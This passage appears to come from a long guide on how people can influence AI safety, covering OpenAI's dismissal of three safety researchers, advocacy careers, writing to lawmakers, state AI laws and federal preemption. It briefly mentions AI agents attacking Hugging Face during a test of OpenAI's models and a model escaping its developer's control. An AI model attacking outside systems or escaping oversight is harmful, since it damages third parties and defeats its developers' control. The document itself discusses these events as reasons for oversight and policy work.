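- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on.
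- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, checked with his managers and understood that senior leaders supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

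OpenAI disputed their account on 9 October. It said that they had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no details. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The two sides may agree on more of the facts than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared edited material and Wang opened the email. The dispute is largely about whether OpenAI's rules allowed these actions. A company whose systems attract hackers has good reason to control sensitive information, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But if its policies were as clear as it says, it could publish the relevant ones and the dates they took effect. Until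 it does, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Whistleblower law would probably not have helped Korbak or Balesni, even if everything in the letter is true. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to nonprofits or rival companies, and the researchers describe their contact with outsiders as part of their jobs. An employee in a similar role should get written approval that specifies what they may share and with whom.

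The three asked OpenAI to keep its promises on outside evaluators, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, so the dismissals did not end such work altogether. Their effect on the remaining staff is harder to measure, because nobody can count the concerns they decide not to raise.

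### What gives employees leverage

AI companies compete for a few top researchers, and some have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. A threat to quit is much more credible from a researcher whom three rivals want to hire than from a replaceable employee. Junior staff can gain some of this power by acting with senior colleagues.

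Employees don't always use their leverage for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used theirs to help Sam Altman return after the board dismissed him. Many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's success. Researchers' influence can also frustrate governments. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

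Public attention gives employees a second kind of leverage, because companies worry about what customers, investors and legislators will think. Even employees with ordinary skills can use it, but it depends on news coverage and on employees knowing something worth telling. A company can therefore reduce this leverage by letting fewer people see its most powerful models.

Automation threatens the first kind of leverage directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 researchers threaten to quit and the company would need six months to replace each of them. It would lose 20 person-years of research. If AI agents already do nine-tenths of that work, it would lose only two. The people who remain may become more powerful for a while, if each supervises hundreds of agents and the company can't yet do without them. They will lose that power if the agents learn to supervise one another.

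When a company has fewer employees, fewer people can also report wrongdoing. If ten people and thousands of AI agents run its most dangerous project, only those ten can report what happens there. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think their employers may be close to automating AI research, so they have reason to use their influence soon and to ask for more than company policies. A law requiring companies to record what their agents do, and to give independent investigators access to those records, would still work when few employees were left to speak up.

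## Moving into policy, advocacy or another non-research career

A law that gives investigators access to AI agents' records needs people to draft it, find the votes for it and enforce it. None of them has to be an AI researcher. These are eight of the main jobs outside research:

| Job | A normal week | A decision it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative aide | Meets constituents and lobbyists, briefs the legislator, drafts amendments and questions for hearings | Which bills the legislator sponsors or opposes |
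| Civil servant | Drafts rules and guidance, consults companies, checks compliance | What a law requires in practice |
| Professional advocate | Meets legislators' staff, negotiates wording, holds a coalition together | Whether a bill survives, and in what form |
| Organiser | Recruits volunteers, runs local meetings and days of phone calls to legislators | Whether legislators hear from voters before they decide |
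| Lawyer | Drafts bills, files court briefs, advises whistleblowers | How a court or attorney general applies existing law |
| Journalist | Interviews sources, checks documents, writes | Whether a company changes a practice it had kept quiet |
| Security specialist | Looks for weaknesses, limits who has access, responds to break-ins | How well a company protects its models |
| Operations manager | Runs hiring, budgets and contracts | How fast an organisation can grow |

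Legislative aides and civil servants work closest to government decisions, but they usually can't campaign in public, and AI may take up only a small part of their week. Advocates can spend all their time on AI, but they have to persuade the people who make the decisions.

Lawyers can sometimes get results without a new law. When OpenAI tried to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a review of advocacy careers, describes how a small litigation nonprofit briefed their offices and helped organise a public letter about the safeguards that the change would remove. The attorneys general eventually imposed several legal controls. They might have done so anyway, but the nonprofit reached them before they decided.

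Employers also want people for less visible work. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board, found that AI companies particularly wanted information security skills. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management experience combined with operations, strategy or policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are scarce, and former project managers or executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers.

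### Is advocacy short of people?

*An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, based on a count of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to sort people, mostly by job title. For example, he counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did.

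Some of his choices raise the ratio and others lower it. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding, and he left out the 22 people at the research group Epoch AI because much of their work is forecasting. He also considered what would happen if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional. The ratio changes less than one might expect:

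| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his own staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With credit for researchers' part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

The count also omits government employees, most professors, and researchers in Britain whose work American officials might use. Green-Lowe kept the list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. He also had an interest in the result, since the series opens with an appeal for donations to his group. The estimate is more than a year old, and advocacy groups have been hiring since.

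Even a perfect count wouldn't show what the ratio should be. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a hundred carpenters but a sixth adds almost nothing if there is only one carpenter. The comparison is less convincing for research that many people can reuse. One well-drafted bill can serve advocates in twenty states, and civil servants can use a good paper without an advocate bringing it to them.

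His experience in Congress is better evidence of a shortage. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Explaining this to them required no new research. 80,000 Hours has also heard that advocacy groups struggle to find good candidates, partly because advocacy, unlike research, has no established training route. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 ranked advocacy first among the fields needing more resources. I think the shortage is real, but job-seekers can infer very little about their own chances from the figure of 3.6.

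### The small number of paid posts

A field can need many more advocates and still have few jobs for them. If the number of advocacy jobs grew by 30% in a year from Green-Lowe's figure of 56, that would add about 17 jobs in the whole country.

Beginners face the worst odds. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open posts of all kinds at eight AI safety organisations, none of them frontier companies, on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out jobs that employers fill without advertising, but those mostly go to people with contacts.

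*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. If each applicant spent three hours applying, together they spent about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. A senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Yet some posts stayed empty for months because employers preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire.

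Employers mostly lack people who need little supervision. Hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, according to BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Employers told MATS Research in 23 interviews that governance candidates often had strong technical skills but no direct experience of government. A former legislative aide is therefore in a much better position than a recent graduate who has read widely on AI policy.

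Experience in an unrelated field may not be enough to find paid work in AI safety. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of treating her paid work as a web designer "like a side project". She redesigned one AI safety organisation's website and another's events page for free, took a course and went to conferences. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

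### Changing career in steps

A good first step is to try the work for a few weekends. Someone interested in advocacy can volunteer for an election campaign or a local group and phone strangers. 80,000 Hours warns that people who dislike adapting their message to an audience, or who would be unhappy with incremental progress, probably won't enjoy advocacy. Someone drawn to the civil service can read a proposed regulation and send the agency a comment on it. People who find the work tolerable can apply for a longer trial through GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, a three-month programme that includes people from communications and other non-research backgrounds.

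The first project should resemble the job. Advisers repeatedly told Marais to write in public, but a hiring manager who replied to her thought it was better to show success in the work itself. An expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." An aspiring advocate could write two pages on a pending state bill, take them to a legislator's aide and ask what is missing.

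For most people, the next step is a transitional job. 80,000 Hours suggests spending about a year in a role such as legislative staffing, lobbying or public relations, even if it's unrelated to AI. It considers experience on a legislator's or executive's staff the most valuable, and says moving from government to advocacy is easier than moving the other way.

Finally, it helps to set a date to review the plan and to decide in advance what would count as progress. After six months, for example, a person might expect to have had two interviews, or one piece of work used by someone they didn't already know. If neither has happened, it makes sense to change the plan or stop, because another six months of the same applications will probably produce the same result.

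### A lawyer with six months' savings

Suppose a product-liability lawyer in Chicago wants to move into AI policy. She spends $5,000 a month and has saved $30,000. She could resign and search full time, or keep her job and search in the evenings.

She plans to apply to five fellowships and ten jobs. For a rough idea of the odds, she looks at MATS, the research fellowship, where the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. She also knows that one employer interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely finds at least 20 candidates per round who look qualified at once, so even a well-qualified applicant might have a 5% chance. As a newcomer, she guesses 3% for each fellowship and 2% for each job. Her chance of at least one offer is then:

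1 − (0.97⁵ × 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 30%

This is probably too high, because it treats the applications as independent, and a gap in her CV that puts off one employer will put off others.

At ten hours each, the 15 applications would take 150 hours, or about six hours a week for six months. She can do that without resigning. If she resigns, she has at least a 70% chance of ending the six months with no offer and no savings.

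Her savings would last longer if she took a transitional job. If a state legislator's office paid her $4,000 a month after tax, her savings would cover the $1,000 monthly shortfall for two and a half years.

She could also apply for the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in government offices and think tanks in Washington. According to *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), the standard salary is $130,000, past fellows include lawyers and doctors, and applicants don't need policy experience. Training is part-time and remote, so she could keep her job until the placement began. Horizon reports in *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* that all its fellows find placements, but it trained only 35 in 2026. The placement rate covers only people Horizon has already accepted, so she can't use it to estimate her own chances as an applicant.

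Timing is a bigger problem, because applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026. If Horizon keeps the same timetable, she could apply in August 2027 and start work in summer 2028.

Horizon's Career Accelerator is more flexible. It offers mid-career professionals money and contacts for a transition of three to 12 months, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). But in its 2025 funding form, Horizon capped support at $50,000 and excluded lobbying and campaign work. The programme could help her into a think tank, but probably not into many of the advocacy jobs that people in the field say they can't fill.

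Given these numbers, she should keep her job, apply in the evenings, and leave only for a paid post. A nurse with the same savings could make the same calculation. Horizon looks for evidence of expertise in a technology, so a nurse who has helped a hospital test its AI tools would have a stronger application than one who has only taken a course.

### Influence without changing jobs

That nurse might also do more good by staying at the hospital, because many institutions outside government make rules about AI, and their own members or employees write them.

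Unions can negotiate rules on AI into their contracts. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given is AI-generated. The writers were mainly protecting their pay and credit, but they won enforceable limits on AI before Congress passed any. A nurses' union could bargain for the right to overrule an AI recommendation, or to see reports of the system's errors.

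Professional bodies set standards that apply well beyond one employer. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued an ethics opinion stating that lawyers who use generative AI remain responsible for checking its output and protecting clients' secrets. The opinion isn't binding, but state bars and courts often consult the association's guidance. A lawyer who joins a state bar's ethics or technology committee can help write that state's guidance on AI.

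Purchasing rules can influence the AI companies themselves. In 2023 the city of San José started the GovAI Coalition (no relation to the British research centre). Public agencies use it to share standard contract terms for AI and a form on which sellers describe a system's training data, performance and limitations. An employee who helps buy software could adapt these documents and add questions about safety, such as whether independent evaluators have tested the underlying model and how soon the seller must report a serious incident. A hospital has little power over a frontier company by itself, but it has more if other hospitals ask for the same terms.

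Most of these rules deal with everyday harms, and a better contract for a hospital chatbot won't stop a model from escaping its developer's control. But a person can work on them without changing jobs, and may be hard to replace. Hundreds of people might apply for a post at an advocacy group, while perhaps nobody else on a hospital's purchasing committee has thought about AI safety. The first step is to find out who writes the rule and when they will next revise it. The person can then offer them a specific sentence to add.

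### How a career change goes wrong

Poor advocacy can do harm. Legislators' staff have little free time, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can make it harder for other groups to get access. Newcomers should go to their first few meetings with someone experienced.

Career advice can also be too encouraging. Two advice services told Marais that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw job ads asking for them. One reader replied that if demand for generalists were huge, generalists wouldn't have to do months of unpaid work to get a job. Organisations that recruit for AI safety benefit from a larger pool of applicants, but the applicants lose time and income. 80,000 Hours does warn that the advocacy job market is small, and recommends the career only to people who fit it especially well. Anyone getting individual advice should ask how many people with a similar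 background the adviser helped last year, and how many of them now have paid jobs in the field.

Some plans take too long. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI could do nearly all of today's jobs by 2030. If the Chicago lawyer starts a two-year Horizon placement in summer 2028, she will finish it in 2030. Someone who begins a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 won't graduate until 2030 either, and any transitional job would come after that.

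A long plan may still be worthwhile, since AI could progress more slowly than expected and governments will need capable staff either way. But if two routes are similar, the better one is usually whichever puts a person near a real decision within a year. The lawyer, for example, might take the job in the state legislator's office now and apply to Horizon from there.

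## Contacting lawmakers and other public officials

Legislators' aides spend part of each week reading messages from people outside AI policy. Writing one takes less than an hour. The message is much more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it and hasn't yet decided what to do.

### Whom to write to, and when

Start with your own legislators, because most offices check a sender's address and give little weight to people who live elsewhere. CAIS's *Take Action on AI*, a web tool from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, looks up a person's state and federal representatives. The legislature's website will usually show which committee has a bill and what happens next. The right request depends on the stage:

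| Stage | Who decides | A useful request |
|---|---|---|
| No bill yet | A legislator looking for something to sponsor | Introduce a bill like one that another state has passed |
| In committee | The chair and members | Hold a hearing, or adopt a particular amendment |
| Awaiting a floor vote | Every member of the chamber | Vote yes or no |
| On the governor's desk | The governor | Sign or veto it |
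| After it becomes law | The agency that writes the detailed rules | Change a particular sentence in the draft |

If your legislator isn't on the committee, you can ask them to co-sponsor the bill or speak to the chair. FARE, an American food-allergy charity that trains volunteers to lobby, recommends writing when a committee or floor vote is on the calendar. That works for a yes-or-no request, but the wording is mostly settled by then, so it's better to ask for an amendment earlier. FARE also suggests checking the legislator's record first, so you don't ask them to support a bill they wrote.

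### Turning a weak message into a strong one

Suppose a nurse wants her member of Congress to protect state AI laws. In late 2026 the main bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. She could improve her first draft like this:

| Part | Weak draft | Stronger draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | AI is out of control | H.R. 9925: please protect state laws on AI audits |
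| Sender | A concerned citizen | Her name, her address in the district, and her job at a local hospital |
| Request | Do something before it's too late | Change the bill so that states can keep stronger rules on outside audits |
| Evidence | Everyone knows these companies can't be trusted | OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Personal reason | None | Outside inspectors at her hospital have caught mistakes that the staff had missed |
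| Ending | Wake up! | Will you support this change, and could I speak to the aide who covers technology? |

An aide can record the stronger draft as a position on a particular bill. The weaker one might come from someone who wants to ban AI or someone annoyed by a chatbot. The nurse should check the bill number before sending it, because bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

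Citing evidence helps most with a legislator who disagrees. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, described in The Conversation how he and two colleagues showed local officials an invented email about the minimum wage. Officials thought less of writers who disagreed with them, but were more likely to believe that a writer understood the issue if the email summarised and cited a study. Claiming to have read a lot about the subject helped less. The experiment measured what officials thought of the writer, not how they voted.

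If nobody replies within two weeks, you can phone the office and ask which aide handles the issue. It is best to request a meeting two to four weeks ahead and to expect 15 to 30 minutes, probably with an aide. According to *Ways to take action*, a guide from the London-based campaign group ControlAI, staff are often easier to reach and more influential than their bosses. It helps to bring one page that states the request, and to send a short note afterwards answering any question you couldn't answer during the meeting.

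Access is unequal, however. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group said the attendees were campaign donors rather than only constituents.

### What the experiments found

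Campaigners often cite two experiments by Bergan as showing that messages from constituents raise the chance of a favourable vote by 20% and 12%, but these figures are percentage points. If half of legislators would have supported a bill anyway, a 12-point effect raises support from 50% to 62%, a relative increase of 24%.

Bergan ran the 20-point experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 legislators, a little over a quarter of the state's 424, into two groups. The coalition's supporters emailed only one group, whose members received about three emails each. With so few legislators, the estimate is imprecise. If each group had 60 members and half of them would have supported the bill anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of nine points or more about a third of the time.

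Bergan (2015) describes the other experiment, which he ran with Rick Cole on a Michigan bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about the bill and, if they agreed, connected them to their legislator. In the final vote, legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Raising the target above 22 made no detectable difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few people that even 22 calls stand out.

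Bullying drew little attention as an issue, and the parties had no fixed positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues. AI also drew little attention in most state capitols a few years ago, but it draws much more after a year of break-ins by AI agents, so a call about a prominent AI bill probably has less effect than these experiments suggest.

Later experiments with lobbyists found little effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual briefings on pending bills. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to co-sponsor the bills he explained. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information,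 support rose by about four points. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators and asked them to post their support on Twitter, also with no detectable effect.

The lobbyists provided expertise, whereas Bergan's callers showed legislators what some of their voters wanted. An experiment by Yan (2020), which Camp and colleagues cite, compared the two approaches. Calls from an interest group's staff did not increase support for its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. An ordinary person writing about AI should therefore make clear that they live in the district, and need not worry about sounding less expert than a lobbyist.

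Surveys of congressional staff are more encouraging but weaker evidence. In one, 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could lead an undecided member to consider doing what the writers asked. But staff have a good reason to tell researchers that they listen to voters, and a member may consider a request without granting it.

### What one message might be worth

The online essay *Writing Your Representatives* uses Bergan's results to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. Its median estimate is 17,000 for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The essay assumes smaller effects than Bergan found and adjusts the Congress estimate for larger constituencies and heavier mail.

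By this estimate, a message to a state legislator is about 130 times as likely to change a vote's outcome as a message to Congress, so writing to Congress first makes sense only if the federal law would do about 130 times as much good. A law that binds every frontier company might do that much, but many state bills would still be better to write about first, especially in California, where several of those companies are based.

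These numbers are uncertain because they come from one bill in each of two states. They are also averages across messages. If 22 calls have the same effect as 65, the first few calls matter most, and a person can do more by writing about a bill that nobody else in the district has noticed.

### How the Senate came to reject the moratorium

Preemption is when a federal law or rule blocks states from making or enforcing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

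Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from state officials. Forty attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians' organisations and AI safety groups lobbied senators and coordinated letters. Large technology companies and investors wanted relief from state rules, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium.

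Citizens called and wrote to public officials, some because groups such as PauseAI US asked them to. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of those messages, or a way to separate their effect from that of 17 governors.

Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. She withdrew her support the day before the vote, after critics objected that this version would still endanger state protections for children and musicians. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. A call to Blackburn's office in June from a constituent in Nashville therefore probably mattered far more than a call to a senator who had already decided.

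### Where preemption stands now

By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

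In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, some within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

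As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict, but the privacy group EPIC argues that the agency lacks the authority. Federal pressure may change state laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and EPIC complained that the new version had lost many safety and testing requirements.

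The next contest is over the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws and protect children. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), but Trump can still veto a bill. The wording of the preemption section is probably the best subject for people writing to Congress this winter.

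### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. More than 100 current and former AI company employees and over 125 entertainers signed letters urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Members of the public also wrote in, and polls mostly showed support, but several of the state's Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

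Newsom also asked a group of academics to recommend something better. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it that September. The law doesn't require outside audits, because Wiener dropped that requirement before the final vote.

The public's influence on SB 53 is hard to see. The organised campaign for SB 1047 lost, but it probably helped SB 53, because Newsom then needed to show he had an alternative. The academics, Newsom and Anthropic more visibly influenced the law's contents.

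New York's RAISE Act is a clearer test of what letters can do once a bill reaches the governor. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. In December more than 150 parents asked her to sign it without changes. She signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The parents may still have helped to prevent a veto.

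### The attorneys general and OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets.

Dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned their attorney general over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Rivals intervened for their own reasons. Meta wrote to California's attorney general, and Elon Musk sued. Ordinary citizens could write or sign petitions, but lawyers and former insiders did most of the visible work.

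In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan, with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

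The attorneys general might have demanded some of this anyway, but the advocates chose well in approaching them, because the two officials could impose conditions without waiting for a legislature. The conditions also have limits, since a power to stop releases did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of OpenAI's models.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Between late 2024 and May 2025, ControlAI's staff individually briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By December 2025, more than 100 British politicians had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Citizens could help by using its email template to write to their representatives, but the professional staff obtained the meetings and asked politicians for their signatures.

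ControlAI's campaign gained unusual access for a small organisation, but it is less clear whether it changed policy. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and it still hadn't introduced a bill when the campaign passed 100 supporters. A politician risks little by backing a statement, so a better measure of the campaign's influence would be how many supporters later propose an amendment or vote against their party's leaders.

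### Answering a public consultation

Governments often ask for comments before they make a rule, and anyone may reply. The most useful replies answer the numbered questions in the request, quote the sentence the writer wants to change and supply evidence officials may not have. In formal US rulemaking, an agency must respond to significant comments, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't. That duty generally doesn't apply to policy statements like the one the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

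A British consultation on AI and copyright, which closed in February 2025, drew more than 11,500 responses. The government's preferred option was to let companies train AI on published work unless the owner opted out. Only 3% of respondents who used the online form chose that option, while 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. The government later dropped its preference.

Many of the respondents were writers and artists defending their incomes, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Creative-industry groups had organised them, well-known musicians were protesting, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted for stronger protection. The replies mattered as part of that pressure. A lone response on catastrophic risk has no such movement behind it, so it needs to be useful to the official who reads it.

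### How messages fail

Form letters are the most common mistake in contacting lawmakers. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, by the political scientist John Cluverius, argues that sending 10,000 emails now costs a group about as much as sending 100. Legislators' inboxes have filled with duplicates, and the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* says that legislators take messages less seriously as more of them arrive.

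Form letters can be worth sending. Many of the emails in the New Hampshire experiment were probably form letters, and three were enough to be noticeable in a district of about 3,000 people. A few would probably stand out less in a congressional office, which may receive 3,000 messages a week. People who have only two minutes can still send the template, but rewriting it in their own words is better if they have 20.

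Vague requests fail because the legislator can agree without doing anything. If a legislator replies, "I share your concern about AI," the constituent probably didn't ask for a vote, an amendment or a hearing.

Factual mistakes in a letter give an aide an easy reason to ignore the rest of it. For example, it would be wrong to write that Trump has abolished state AI laws, because his order only tells officials to challenge them and withholds some money. Before sending a message, it helps to check the bill's number, its latest text and whether it is still pending.

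AI makes it easy to produce thousands of letters that look personal. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with a difference of less than two percentage points. Emails written by today's models would be even harder to detect.

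Bulk messages are not a good tactic. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Campaigns on both sides had used false or stolen names. If officials come to expect fake messages, they will discount real letters too. Using a chatbot to find the right committee or shorten a draft is reasonable if the writer checks the facts and sends one message, under their own name, that they could defend if an aide phoned back.

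## Voting and spending money in elections

Elections decide which officials will read those letters. Voting takes little time, but it helps AI safety only if the voter knows how the candidates differ on it.

### Finding out where candidates stand

The best evidence about a candidate is something they did that took effort or lost them allies, such as sponsoring a bill. Curi (2026) picked out several congressional candidates this way in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Manny Rutinel had sponsored Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener had written California's.

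A lopsided final vote, such as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, can reveal little about any one legislator. Co-sponsorships, amendments and committee votes usually show more clearly how legislators differ.

Scorecards save voters time, but it helps to know what they measure. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes one that rates every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), based on their votes and statements. The parties' average scores were close on safety, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A low overall score may therefore reflect a dislike of data centres rather than concern about dangerous models.

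*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) is a newer tracker that grades members of Congress on what they have said about catastrophic risk. It gave an A or B to 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked the grades of nearly all the senators, but checked House members less thoroughly. Members also aren't bound to vote in line with what they have said, so the tracker's separate list of positions on four safety topics may be more useful than the grades. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares the likely contenders in the next presidential race.

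Donors provide another clue. Much of the AI money in elections comes from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Molly White's database Tech Influence Watch lists this money by race and candidate, for example in *Election results*. Voters need it because the names on the adverts reveal little about the groups' aims. Think Big and American Mission want light regulation, while Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC want stronger safeguards.

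A candidate doesn't choose a super PAC's support, though, and may not have earned it. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that AI-sceptic groups spent the most against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted had a middling score on data centres and had sponsored a bill to stop households paying for data centres' grid upgrades.

Local and first-time candidates often have no record. A voter can send each of them the same question, such as "Would you vote to require outside audits of companies that build the most capable AI models?" Newspapers and civic groups that publish candidate questionnaires may also agree to add it.

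### What a vote is worth

The standard way to estimate the value of a vote is to multiply its chance of deciding the election by the difference the outcome makes. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that chance for the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 10 million in the closest states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, and less than 1 in a billion in the safest places. Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter looked at about a century of American legislative elections and found that about 1 in 100,000 votes in congressional elections, and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote.

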